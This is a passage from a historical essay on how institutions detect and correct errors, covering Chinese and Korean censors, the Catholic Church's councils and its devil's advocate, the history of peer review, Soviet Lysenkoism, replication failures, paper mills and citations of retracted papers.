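Qing rulers believed that quarrelling censors had helped to bring down the Ming. Mingzhu made this argument in 1687, warning that factions would tear the court apart again if censors could act on rumour. Kangxi ignored him, but later emperors largely agreed with him.

*Corpse Admonition* (Chan 2017) describes how emperors became less tolerant of criticism from censors. Kangxi was fairly lenient towards censors who criticised his government. The Yongzheng (reigned 1723–35) and Qianlong (1735–96) emperors were hostile to them and suspected factional motives behind their reports. Both relied more on secret letters from officials they trusted, which bypassed the Censorate. Censors still reported the faults of other officials, but they no longer had much influence over the emperor's own conduct.

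One formal change was the merger of the two bodies of speaking officials. Under the Ming, the Offices of Scrutiny were separate from the Censorate, and their supervising secretaries could send back a faulty edict before it took effect. The Yongzheng emperor placed the Offices under the Censorate, in 1723 by the usual dating. (Chan calls the absorbed body the Censorial Bureau, but that was the Censorate's predecessor, which the first Ming emperor abolished in 1380.) Censors could still return an edict that contained mistakes, but all the speaking officials now answered to the same chiefs, so anyone who could intimidate those chiefs could quieten both groups.

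The merger openly changed the rules, so only the rest of the decline counts as drift. No emperor announced an end to remonstrance, and Yongzheng and Qianlong insisted that officials could still remonstrate, but officials had less and less reason to do so.

In 1799 the Jiaqing emperor promised to hear frank opinions while he was removing a corrupt favourite of his father's. Hong Liangji, a minor official who was not a censor, wrote that the emperor should have punished the favourite's followers too. The emperor had him arrested and exiled, then pardoned him within months. Chan cites the historians Lin Qian and Ju Hua, who found that no censor reported corrupt officials or political scandals between 1800 and 1810. The emperor himself complained of wrongdoing in local government, so there was misconduct to report.

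Some educated men outside the Censorate drew courage from Hong's pardon, and protest revived later in the century. Its most extreme form was suicide. In 1879 Wu Kedu, a minor official and former censor, killed himself to protest how the Empress Dowager Cixi had arranged the succession. His death forced a debate, but Chan argues that Cixi, with the help of her close associates, came out of it with more authority than before.

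### Korea's three offices

The Joseon dynasty, which ruled Korea from 1392 to 1910, adapted the Chinese system and gave the officials who criticised the king more power over him than their Chinese counterparts had. The Office of the Inspector-General watched other officials, and the Office of the Censor-General criticised the king's decisions. A third body, the Office of Special Counselors, looked after the royal library. Its scholars advised the king on the Confucian classics and increasingly joined in the criticism.

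The first two offices could also block some of the king's choices, because many lower-ranking appointees needed their approval before taking up their posts. Officials from these offices also met the king at the royal lectures, regular sessions on Confucian texts that often turned into arguments about current policy. If he ignored them, they could refuse to work or resign together.

Court historians put a different kind of pressure on the king by attending his meetings and writing down what he said and did. After his death, officials compiled the historians' drafts into the annals of his reign. The king was not supposed to read the drafts, because historians who expected him to read them would leave things out. In 1404 King Taejong fell from his horse while hunting and told the people around him not to let the historian know, but the annals record both the fall and the request. In 1431 his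 son, King Sejong, asked to read the finished annals of Taejong's reign, but his ministers talked him out of it.

The prospect of a bad record gave a king who cared about his reputation reason to behave well in front of the court historians, but it was much less use against a king who was willing to kill them. Yeonsangun, who took the throne in 1494, faced a stream of objections from the remonstrance offices in his first years, on matters as small as the certification of Buddhist monks. In 1498 officials compiling his father's annals found that the historian Kim Il-son had copied into his draft an essay by his teacher that seemed to condemn Yeonsangun's great-grandfather for seizing the throne in 1455. A rival faction called this treason. The king obtained the offending passages, executed Kim and several others, and had the teacher's corpse dug up and mutilated. The rule against reading drafts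 had worked only if everyone who handled them was discreet, and some of those people were Kim's enemies.

The second purge came in 1504. Yeonsangun had learned that his mother, a deposed queen, had been poisoned on his father's orders. He killed officials he connected with her death, and also men he had only exiled in 1498. He then abolished the Office of the Censor-General, the Office of Special Counselors and the royal lectures, and the critics had no means of stopping him. In 1506 a group of senior officials and soldiers deposed him in a coup and put his half-brother Jungjong on the throne. The new government soon brought back the offices and the lectures. It also compiled a record of Yeonsangun's reign that emphasizes his cruelty, though the compilers served the king who had replaced him and had good reason to make him look bad.

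Remonstrance declined in China even though the office stayed open. In Korea, a king closed the offices, but they were later restored with their powers intact. The right to block appointments and the secrecy of the drafts may have made Korean critics harder to ignore, but these rules cannot explain why anyone restored the offices after 1506. The critics' social position is a more likely explanation. Korean officials came mostly from established families whose standing did not depend on a single king, and King Jungjong owed his throne to men of that class. The Qing emperors, by contrast, had conquered China with their own armies and could turn to a Manchu aristocracy when Chinese officials displeased them. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with only two countries to compare.

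### Critics who went too far

The leading critic under Jungjong was a young scholar named Jo Gwang-jo. Soon after joining the Office of the Censor-General in 1515, he demanded the dismissal of his own colleagues because they had asked the king to punish two men for an unwelcome petition. He and his allies also pressed Jungjong to close a royal office for Daoist rites, which the king reluctantly did in 1518. In 1519 they made him cancel the honours of about three-quarters of the men rewarded for the 1506 coup. Within days the king had Jo arrested, and soon afterwards ordered him to take poison.

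Historians often present this period as a struggle between the king, an established faction called the Hungu and a reforming one called the Sarim (Kim 2021, *Royal Joseon Sogyŏksŏ and Pŏpcho*). There were four major purges, the last in 1545, with punishments ranging from dismissal to execution. The historian Edward Wagner instead saw an institutional conflict between the remonstrance offices and the State Council, which acted for the king. Wagner's view seems to fit Jo's career better, because Jo's power to press the king came from the offices he held.

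The charge of overcorrection is only partly fair to Jo, because some of the honours he cancelled had probably gone to men who did little in the coup. The Donglin are easier to fault, because they treated events at court, including a madman's intrusion into the palace in 1615 and an emperor's death in 1620 after a month on the throne, as parts of one long plot, and took disagreement about the plot as a sign of bad character. Dardess thinks that the official history of 1626, though malicious, cast real doubt on whether the plot existed.

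The Donglin also made enemies over minor matters. In November 1624 the grand secretary who had drafted the reply to Yang Lian arrived very late for a sacrifice at the imperial temple. Huang Zunsu pleaded with his colleagues to overlook it, but they impeached the man and demanded that he receive the corporal punishment the law prescribed. The grand secretary responded by drawing circles beside his enemies' names on a copy of the official staff list, and dismissals soon followed. Huang died in the purge. His son, the philosopher Huang Zongxi, never doubted that the Donglin were the better men, but he blamed them for driving their opponents to seek revenge through Wei.

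## Could the Catholic Church bind itself to regular review?

Critics in China and Korea needed a ruler who was willing to listen, and they could not control when he was. In October 1417 a council of the Catholic Church tried to avoid this problem. It decreed that general councils, assemblies of bishops and other clergy from the whole church, should meet at fixed intervals forever, whether or not the pope wanted them. Popes called councils on schedule twice and then stopped. A more modest measure, an official whose job was to argue against proposed saints, lasted almost four hundred years.

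### Three popes at once

In 1378 the cardinals, the senior clergy who elect popes, chose Urban VI in Rome. Within months most of them said a mob had frightened them into it, and they elected a rival, who settled in Avignon. The kingdoms of Europe split between the two. In 1409 a council at Pisa declared both men's successors deposed and elected a third pope, but the other two refused to step down.

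John XXIII, the second pope of the third line, summoned a new council to the German city of Constance in 1414, with the support of the German king, Sigismund. (The Church no longer counts him as a pope, which is why the pope who reigned from 1958 to 1963 was also called John XXIII.) In March 1415 John offered to resign and then fled the city. The members stayed, and on 6 April they passed a decree known by its opening words, *Haec Sancta*. In it, the council claimed that its power came directly from Christ, that everyone, including a pope, had to obey it on matters of faith, the ending of the schism and the general reform of the church, and that it could punish anyone who refused. Documenta Catholica Omnia's *1414- Concilium Constantiense* gives an English text.

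A week earlier the members had approved a weaker version. According to the encyclopedia article *Constance, Council of*, the cardinals had protested to Sigismund against a broad statement of councils' superiority, so one of them read out a text that covered only faith and the schism. The April decree added reform and extended the duty of obedience to any other lawful general council. The weaker text would have mattered little once the schism was over, but the April decree also applied to future popes.

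The council ended the schism. It deposed John in May 1415, and the Roman pope resigned that July. In July 1417 the council deposed the Avignon pope, who never accepted the sentence. Martin V became pope that November, and almost all of Europe recognised him.

### The timetable

A month before that election, the council passed the decree *Frequens*. It required another council five years after Constance closed, a second seven years after that one ended, and then one every ten years. Before each council closed, the pope had to name the place of the next with the members' consent. If he failed to, they would name it themselves. He could bring the date forward in an emergency but could never postpone it.

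The council also provided for future schisms. If two men claimed to be pope, a council had to meet within a year, the clergy had to attend without waiting for a summons, and the claimants lost their powers as soon as it opened. The members therefore knew how to write an automatic rule, but they did not write one for ordinary councils. *Frequens* also provided no money and set no penalty for a pope who let the date pass. *Haec Sancta* said disobedient popes could be punished, but only a council could impose the punishment, so this was no use against a pope who failed to hold one. The same difficulty can arise with review dates in AI laws.

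At the end of October the council listed eighteen subjects on which the new pope would have to make reforms before the council dissolved. One was on what grounds and how a pope could be corrected or deposed. The council closed in April 1418 without settling that question.

Martin kept to the timetable set by *Frequens*. The next council opened at Pavia on 23 April 1423, five years and a day after Constance closed. Plague soon drove it to Siena, where few senior clergy came. The members chose Basel for the following council, and early in 1424 Martin's representatives dissolved the meeting, which had corrected almost nothing in the church.

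### Basel

Martin appointed a president for the Basel council on 1 February 1431 and died less than three weeks later. His successor, Eugenius IV, tried to dissolve it that December, when few delegates had arrived. The members refused to leave. Documenta Catholica Omnia's *1431- Concilium Basiliense* includes their decree of February 1432, which cited both Constance decrees and declared that not even a pope could dissolve or move the council without its consent. In April they gave Eugenius three months to withdraw the dissolution and come to Basel, or to send representatives if he was unfit to travel. Most of the cardinals and several rulers backed the council, and Eugenius gave in in December 1433.

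The council also reversed a policy that had gone badly wrong. Constance had burned the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus in 1415, although Sigismund had promised him safe passage, and several crusades against his followers had since failed. Basel invited up to two hundred Bohemians to argue their case and guaranteed their safe return even if the talks failed. The two sides reached a compromise in 1436.

The council's relations with the pope broke down over money and a planned meeting with the Greeks. In 1435 the council abolished annates, payments to Rome from the first year's income of a church office, which cut off a large part of the pope's revenue. Meanwhile the Byzantine emperor, who wanted help against the Turks, had offered to discuss reuniting the Greek and Latin churches. The pope and a minority at Basel wanted to hold the meeting in Italy, and the majority wanted it elsewhere. Both sides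 sent ships to Constantinople in 1437, and the Greeks boarded the pope's. More than 700 people came with them to Ferrara, according to *Council of Basle*, and the pope had to support them.

In January 1438 those who had stayed at Basel suspended Eugenius. In May 1439 they declared it a truth of the faith that a council is superior to a pope, which made anyone who persistently denied it a heretic, and on 25 June they deposed him. Eleven days later, in Florence, Eugenius's council approved a union with the Greeks, though the union had little lasting effect. In November Basel elected the duke of Savoy as Felix V, so there were two popes again.

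Eugenius had already made the papal case that September. He accused the men at Basel of extorting votes and of filling the council with low-ranking clergy, runaways and escaped criminals. He said they had tried to wreck the union with the Greeks and were now splitting the church. He also attacked the legal basis of their claims, arguing that the followers of only one of the three popes had passed *Haec Sancta*, and that this pope had fled.

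Eugenius was not a neutral witness, and he had tried to close the council long before it did most of these things. But Basel did give votes to many clergy below the rank of bishop, and it did cause a schism, when Constance had met to end an earlier one. Even Cardinal Cesarini, who had presided at Basel and defended it against the first dissolution, switched to the pope's side in 1438.

His legal argument was riskier, because Martin V's electors had acted on the authority of Constance, and a pope who denied that authority cast doubt on his own succession. Some Catholic writers answer that the assembly became a true council only in July 1415, when the Roman pope summoned it again just before he resigned. On this view Martin's election was valid, but *Haec Sancta* was invalid because it was passed before that summons. Theologians still disagree about whether the decree was an emergency measure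 or a permanent rule.

### Why the councils stopped

Many people in the fifteenth-century church complained about abuses, which councils could judge. Remedying them was harder, because a council had no means of its own to make a pope obey, and its members depended on their own incomes or on rulers at home while it sat. At Constance the rulers wanted to end the schism, and each of the three popes had the support of only part of Europe. By 1439 most rulers recognised Eugenius and saw more to gain by bargaining with both sides. Charles VII of France had adopted many of Basel's reforms the year before, including a council every ten years, but he would not help Basel coerce the pope. German princes later won concessions from Rome and also stopped supporting Basel. In April 1449 Felix resigned and the council dissolved itself.

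Without pressure from rulers, popes stopped calling councils. In January 1460 Pius II issued the decree *Execrabilis* (dated 1459 because the papal year then began in March), which forbade anyone to appeal from a pope to a future council. As a young man he had worked for the council of Basel and been Felix's secretary. Now he said that people made such appeals to escape punishment, and he ridiculed them for appealing to a body that did not exist and might meet at any time or never. The date of the next council would have been known if popes had obeyed *Frequens*.

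People kept appealing to future councils anyway (Tietze, 2009, *Die Bulle Execrabilis Pius’ II. aus dem Jahr 1460 und ihre Auswirkungen*), but for half a century no council met to hear them. Julius II summoned one in 1511, after rebel cardinals backed by the French king had already assembled their own (Documenta Catholica Omnia, *1512-1517- Concilium Lateranum V*). Since Julius's council, the Catholic Church has held only three general councils, opening in 1545, 1869 and 1962, although the rule of 1417 would have required about fifty.

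### An official whose job was to object

Catholics ask saints to pray for them, and the pope decides who is a saint. He usually first beatifies a candidate, which permits people to venerate them in a particular place or religious order, and then canonises them, which requires the whole Church to recognise them as a saint. Because the Church treats canonisation as infallible, it has to find any mistake beforehand. A candidate's supporters may not look hard for one, since a new saint brings pilgrims and prestige to a town or religious order.

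From 1587 a church lawyer in Rome, the promoter of the faith, had to oppose each candidate for sainthood. People called him the devil's advocate. He examined the evidence and wrote down every serious objection, for example that a witness was unreliable or a supposed miracle had a natural cause. The candidate's lawyers had to answer him in writing, and the important steps were invalid unless he took part. Prospero Lambertini, who held the post for about twenty years in the early eighteenth century, wrote the standard work on canonisation and later became Pope Benedict XIV.

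The pope appointed the promoter and made the final decision, so the promoter was independent not of the pope but of the candidate's supporters, whose claims he checked. The office probably outlasted *Frequens* largely because a devil's advocate protected popes from embarrassment, while the regular councils it required threatened their power. The promoter also ran less risk than a Chinese censor, because everyone knew that raising objections was his job. For the same reason, people may discount a standing opponent's objections.

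### What changed in 1983

In January 1983 John Paul II rewrote the procedure and, according to Barro and McCleary (2017) in *Protestant Competition is Good for Saints*, eliminated the devil's advocate. The official title, promoter of the faith, survives, but its holder now chairs a meeting of theologians who assess each case and no longer has to argue against the candidate. Another official, the relator, supervises the preparation of the evidence. Barro, McCleary and McQuoid (2010), in *Economics of Sainthood (a preliminary investigation)*, describe the new process as cooperative and academic, whereas the old one resembled a lawsuit. The reform also cut the number of miracles required at each stage from two to one, and the wait between a candidate's death and the opening of a case from fifty years to five.

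Barro and McCleary's counts leave out martyrs, people killed for their faith, whom popes often name in large groups:

| Popes | Beatified | Per year | Canonised | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1590–1922 | 152 | 0.5 | 84 | 0.3 |
| 1922–1978 | 107 | 1.9 | 80 | 1.4 |
| John Paul II, 1978–2005 | 319 | 12.0 | 80 | 3.0 |
| Benedict XVI, 2005–2013 | 92 | 11.7 | 42 | 5.3 |
| Francis, 2013–2016 only | 35 | 9.2 | 33 | 8.7 |

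Popes canonised 164 people in the 388 years before John Paul II, and he and Benedict canonised 122 in the next 34. But the yearly rate had already risen about fivefold after 1922, while the devil's advocate was still arguing against candidates, so the end of that role may not explain the increase.

Beatifications are a better test, because nearly everyone canonised has been beatified first, often decades earlier. The totals in the 2010 paper imply that John Paul II beatified 26 people between his election in October 1978 and the end of 1982. That is about six a year, three times the rate of the popes between 1922 and 1978, so he evidently wanted more saints before he changed the procedure. After the change, from 1983 until his death, the rate doubled to about thirteen a year.

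The shorter wait explains little of the increase. Of the 345 people beatified between 1983 and 2009, only 54 had died less than fifty years before, though the new rule may have let some other cases start sooner. The change in the number of miracles required cannot explain the rise among martyrs, who never needed a miracle to be beatified. McCleary and Barro (2022), in *Martyrs and Confessors*, find that popes beatified about 5 martyrs a year up to 1977, 40 under John Paul II, 97 under Benedict and 165 under Francis. Many had died in the Spanish Civil War. Paul VI had held up those cases until fifty years after the deaths, partly because it was hard to tell who had died for the faith and who for politics. A devil's advocate would have pressed that question, but Paul VI himself delayed the cases and another pope let them proceed.

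Barro and McCleary suggest that popes named more saints to keep Catholics from leaving for Protestant churches, especially in Latin America. They estimate that this competition raised beatifications by up to 50%. That is far too small to explain the increase under John Paul II, who beatified seven times as many people as earlier popes would have in similar conditions, and canonised four times as many. Benedict's many canonisations came mainly from the backlog he inherited, which had grown from 105 people to 344 under John Paul II.

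Most likely, John Paul II wanted more saints and changed the rules partly to get them, and the new rules then made it easier for him and his successors to keep up the pace. We cannot tell how much of the later doubling came from losing the devil's advocate, because the requirement for miracles changed at the same time.

Naming more saints does not necessarily mean the Church is making more mistakes. Some church officials have complained of haste, but the old process may have been too slow. Half of the people beatified between 1592 and 2009 had been dead for more than 81 years, so probably nobody who had known them well was still alive. A slow, adversarial procedure could therefore lose good evidence and keep out deserving candidates.

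Critics of a proposed saint can still testify, but only if Church officials decide to hear them. When the Church was considering Mother Teresa, who had run homes for the dying in Calcutta, for sainthood, officials interviewed the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had written a hostile book about her. He could give his opinion as a witness, but unlike the devil's advocate in the past, he had no right to examine the file or demand a written answer to each objection.

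## How does science find its errors, and when has it failed to?

The Catholic Church once gave a single official the job of objecting to each proposed saint. In science, anyone who understands a published claim may challenge it, but nobody is required to. Whether an error comes to light therefore depends on whether someone has a reason to look for it and can safely report what they find.

### Witnesses to an air pump

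The Royal Society began meeting in London in 1660. Its motto, *nullius in verba*, means roughly "take no man's word for it". At its weekly meetings, members watched experiments and criticised reports from elsewhere. Some of the best-known early experiments used an air pump that Robert Hooke largely built for Robert Boyle in 1659. The pump drew air out of a glass vessel so that people could see how things behaved in a near vacuum.

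Boyle's air pump was expensive and leaked easily. In *Pump and Circumstance*, Shapin (1984) could trace at most seven in the decade after its invention, so hardly anyone could check Boyle's results on a pump of their own. Boyle therefore performed many of his experiments in front of an audience and named the most distinguished people present. He compared them to witnesses in a murder trial, where it took two to convict. Hooke proposed that those present sign a register of what they had seen.

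This was an advance on the alchemists, who worked in private, but it had two weaknesses. People judged a witness partly by rank, so an Oxford professor's word counted for more than an Oxfordshire peasant's. Witnesses to the same experiment were also exposed to the same errors, so if a pump leaked, sixty gentlemen watching it would all see the same wrong result.

It would have been a better check for someone else to repeat the experiments with a second pump. Boyle described his apparatus and methods in great detail so that readers could do this, but few managed it. Seven years after his first trials, he wrote that he had heard of only one or two other working pumps, and of one or two new experiments by their owners.

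### Peer review is younger than it looks

Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the prehistory of peer review, 1665-1965*, show that Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary, only occasionally relied on anyone else's judgement when he edited the *Philosophical Transactions*, which he launched in 1665. He ran the journal as a private business and worked hard to find enough material to fill it. The Society's council licensed each issue to keep out sedition and heresy, and the records show only one work that it ever refused. Many scientists mistakenly believe that journals have sent papers to outside experts ever since the *Transactions* began.

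In 1751 John Hill, a botanist who had failed to become a member of the Royal Society, published a book mocking the weaker papers in its journal, the Philosophical Transactions. One of them described catching waterfowl in Ceylon by wading up to the neck with a clay pot over one's head. The Society took over the journal the next year and had a committee vote on each paper by secret ballot, without discussion. This procedure protected the Society's reputation and made it hard to blame anyone for a bad choice. It was not very selective, and around 1800 about 65% of the papers read at meetings were published.

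Referees began writing reports in the 1830s, after the scholar William Whewell suggested that two members publish a joint opinion on each paper. Whewell and his fellow referee disagreed so strongly about the first paper that they struggled to write a report both would sign. The Society soon made the reports confidential.

Baldwin (2020) explains in *Peer Review* that even then many leading journals did not use referees. The French Academy of Sciences decided against them in 1835 because they would slow publication. In 1936 Albert Einstein withdrew a paper from the American journal *Physical Review* because its editor had shown it to an anonymous specialist. The paper argued that gravitational waves do not exist. The specialist had found a mistake, and Einstein reversed the conclusion before the paper appeared elsewhere.

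Outside review became a mark of respectable science only during the Cold War. American federal spending on research grew 25-fold between 1948 and 1953, and by the mid-1970s members of Congress were attacking particular grants as a waste of money. Scientists replied that only other scientists could judge research, and they largely kept control of funding decisions. Outside review spread more slowly in other countries. In 1989 the editors of *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, were still complaining that Americans expected too much of it, but by the 1990s most journals worldwide used it.

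For most of its history, then, science must have found its errors in some other way. Moxham and Fyfe add that the Royal Society's referees only occasionally considered whether a finding was reliable.

### Rivals as checkers

Scientists compete to be first. By 1900, a researcher who wanted credit for a discovery had to publish it in a reputable journal, which told competitors what to test. Suppose a chemist reports a new reaction, and a second chemist tries to use it as the first stage of another experiment. If the reaction fails repeatedly, the second chemist has noticed a possible error and can gain some reputation by reporting it. Others then try the reaction and judge who is right. If they conclude that the original report was wrong, chemists stop using the reaction and textbooks leave it out.

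Nobody runs this system, so nobody can stop it by bribing or dismissing a single official. But it works well only for claims that other people need. A result that nobody builds on may stay in print untested for decades. The system also needs critics who do not all depend on the same employer, funder and journals, whereas in the Soviet Union one government controlled all three.

### How Soviet genetics lost its critics

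In the 1920s, Soviet geneticists were among the best in the world. Their leading figure, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about fifty countries and became president of the new Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences in 1929. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, promised quicker results. He claimed that farmers could greatly increase yields by chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring. He also thought, wrongly, that the plants would pass the change on to their offspring.

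In November 1929, several other experts called the technique of chilling seeds promising but advised thorough tests before farmers adopted it, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019). The authorities ignored the advice and ordered its use in 1931. Stalin's forced collectivisation had badly damaged farming, and about six million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Geneticists promised new crop varieties in four or five years, and Lysenko promised them in two or three. By 1935 it was clear that chilling seeds took far too much labour and could stop them from germinating. Lysenko blamed these problems on enemies, which suited Stalin.

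Vavilov lost the presidency that year. Between 1936 and 1938 the regime shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members, including his successor, and in 1938 Lysenko became president. The next year Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was trying to make it look as if the country persecuted science. Police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Lysenko took over Vavilov's genetics institute, and a former student who had changed sides took over his plant institute and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers.

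Biologists kept teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko for another five years. Several leading biologists attacked his theories at Moscow State University in late 1947 and early 1948. Lysenko had already asked Stalin for protection. He was growing a branching wheat from seeds that Stalin had given him, and he promised 15,000 kilograms per hectare when ordinary fields yielded 700 or 800. Stalin answered that Lysenko's school of biology was the only scientific one.

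About 700 people attended the academy's session from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's main speech, but some attendees still thought the party would not decide a scientific question. Eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics or the freedom to discuss it. In his closing remarks, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his main speech. Three of the eight recanted immediately, and four recanted later. The geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused. The party expelled him, and he could not return to science for ten years.

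Later that month the minister for higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Lysenko's doctrine. They dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or were demoted. Officials had textbooks and laboratory strains destroyed. At least three biologists killed themselves. Vavilov's brother Sergei, the president of the national Academy of Sciences, promised to devote its biological institutes and journals to Lysenko's theories. He wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". His compromise let him carry out the academy's purge himself, and the academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

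### Why recovery took so long

After Stalin died in 1953, criticism became less dangerous, though his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, also believed Lysenko's promises about harvests. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party's leaders to end Lysenko's control of biology. The signers included the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, whom the government could not easily replace. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser. Some geneticists found shelter in laboratories inside physics institutes, and the first genetics textbook since the 1948 session came out in 1963.

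Genetics returned fully to Soviet teaching and research only after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Even then, Lysenko's followers held many university posts and kept training students. The official who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

Of the five steps, noticing never stopped. Geneticists knew the doctrine was wrong, and farm workers wrote to the authorities about techniques that did not work. The government disabled judgement first, when officials in 1931 settled a question that experts had wanted to test. In 1948 the party declared the question closed. People then lost their careers for reporting errors, and the state used its power of remedy against the critics instead of the mistake. It also tried to destroy the memory of genetics, but only partly succeeded. The wheat breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko, for example, had used genetic methods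 to breed a successful rust-resistant variety, but told the 1948 session that his work rested on Lysenko's doctrine.

The doctrine spread abroad mainly where Moscow had influence. Almost all socialist countries required teachers to present it, and some, including Bulgaria and China, began to persecute geneticists. Leading biologists in Britain, France and West Germany were free to criticise the 1948 session and did so openly. Some Japanese scientists, however, took Lysenko's ideas seriously until the mid-1950s. Within the Soviet Union, physicists were safer than biologists. Party ideologists planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity but dropped it because the country needed nuclear weapons. The error lasted longest where the critics depended on the government and the government thought it could do without their work.

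### Half the findings did not hold up

Science can also fail to correct itself when no tyrant interferes. In 2015 a group led by the psychologist Brian Nosek reported repeating 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. They used the original materials where they could and chose samples large enough to have a good chance of finding the original effects. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that would be unlikely if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the repeats did. The replicators judged that 39% of the repeats matched the original results, which is the figure The New York Times (2026) quotes.

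A much larger project, part of a programme called SCORE, reported in April 2026. The American military's research agency funded SCORE, which involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes how they tested 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education. Reviewers criticised the plan for each repeat in advance. About 49% of the papers held up, meaning that the repeat found a statistically significant result in the same direction. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the repeats, so the share of variation it accounts for, which is the correlation squared, fell from about 6% to 1%.

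Laboratory biology has done no better. In Brazil, 56 laboratories repeated 56 published biomedical experiments. The first version of *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, released in 2025, put the success rate between 15% and 45%, depending on the criterion. According to The Scientist's *Brazilian scientists evaluate reproducibility in biomedical research*, a committee had excluded almost a third of the repeats because laboratories had departed from the agreed methods. The team later found mistakes in its compiled data and revised 26 of the 143 repeats.

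*A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* argues that these figures do not mean half of published science is false, partly because it makes little sense to sort findings into simply true and false. The SCORE figures give some support to this view. The replication rate ranges from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions of success. A replication with about 330 people will find a significant result more than 99% of the time if the real correlation is 0.25, but only about 44% of the time if it is 0.10. Many of the failures may therefore concern effects that exist but are much smaller than originally reported.

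That is still a serious error, especially for anyone who based a policy on the original number, and it took a specially funded project to measure it. Journals prefer new findings, so a psychologist who spends a year repeating someone else's experiment usually gets little credit. A chemist whose next experiment depends on a rival's result has to find out whether it is true, but social scientists can often cite a finding without doing any work that depends on it.

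### Accepting a paper before the results exist

One reform is the registered report, in which researchers submit their question and methods for review before they collect any data. Reviewers can then still improve the design. If the journal accepts the proposal, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan.

*An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis succeeded in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Suppose psychologists test 100 hypotheses, 44 succeed, and journals publish all 44. Successes would make up 96% of the published results only if journals published about two of the 56 failures. Alternatively, researchers may have turned some failures into successes by trying several analyses and reporting the best.

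Part of the gap may have a more innocent cause, because researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a smaller comparison in sport science, found a weaker difference. Across all hypotheses, 54% succeeded in registered reports and 79% in ordinary papers. For first hypotheses alone, the rates were 70% and 86%, a gap that could easily be chance because the study included only ten registered reports.

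A lower success rate also does not prove that the research is better. Another comparison matched registered reports with ordinary papers from the same lead authors and journals. Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* quotes one of its leaders calling the results preliminary evidence of higher quality, because nobody had randomly assigned papers to the two formats. The format is probably a good remedy for selective reporting, but it does much less against invented data.

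### Fraud as a business

Peer reviewers generally assume that the experiments in a paper took place. Companies known as paper mills exploit this by selling fabricated or worthless papers to researchers who need publications for their careers. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports signs that some journal editors were cooperating with the mills. It identifies 45 editors with suspicious records at the journal *PLOS ONE*, 0.25% of its editors. They had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of those it later retracted, or formally withdrew. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted, and one group sent most of their own papers to each other. This is capture on a small scale. Publishers that charge authors for each accepted paper also have a financial reason to check less carefully.

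The usual punishments have not kept up. Richardson and colleagues followed a business called ARDA, which advertised guaranteed publication in a list of journals. One article on roasting hazelnuts appeared in a journal about HIV care. Scopus, a large index of scientific journals, eventually dropped a third of the indexed journals on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of journals overall. ARDA replaced the dropped journals, and its list grew from 14 journals in 2018 to 86 in 2024.

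The number of suspected papers from paper mills has doubled every 1.5 years, retractions every 3.3 years and scientific papers as a whole every 15 years. If those rates continued for six years, suspected fakes would increase sixteenfold and retractions about three and a half times. Some of the growth may come from people searching harder. But experts think most fakes remain undetected, and journals often don't retract the ones that are detected. Journals had retracted only 34% of the 2,213 papers that critics had linked to one another through duplicated images.

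### How long do errors last?

Asking how long errors in science last and whether anyone notices the correction is more useful than asking whether the truth comes out eventually. People who call science self-correcting usually mean that it does, a claim that is hard to disprove because one can always wait longer.

Hartley (2025), in *Citations After Retraction*, gives preliminary figures for how long it took to detect errors in papers that journals have retracted. The average was 2.5 years and the median was one year, so half of the errors were found within a year, but some lasted far longer. These figures cover only errors that somebody caught, not any in papers that nobody has checked.

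Retraction often fails to stop a paper from spreading. Hartley finds that 56% of citations to retracted papers come after the retraction. In biomedicine, *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) finds that 28% of citing passages were written after the year of retraction, so the figure depends heavily on the sample and the method. Only 5.4% of those 13,252 later passages mentioned the retraction.

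Citations tend to fall after a retraction, but citations to most papers also fall as they age. Hsiao and Schneider mention an earlier study in which 240 of 250 retracted papers were cited less than before. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes a study that tried to separate the two effects using 172 papers on clinical trials by one Iranian nutrition researcher. Critics had reported problems in all of them to the journals in 2019. Where editors acted, their notices appeared on average five years after publication, about when citations were peaking. Citations then declined at much the same rate whether or not a paper carried a notice. One researcher's work may not be typical, though the papers appeared in 65 journals.

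Corrections also reach the public slowly. Wikipedia's editors took a median of 228 days to fix a citation to a retracted paper in the physical sciences and 2,720 days, more than seven years, in the life sciences, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*.

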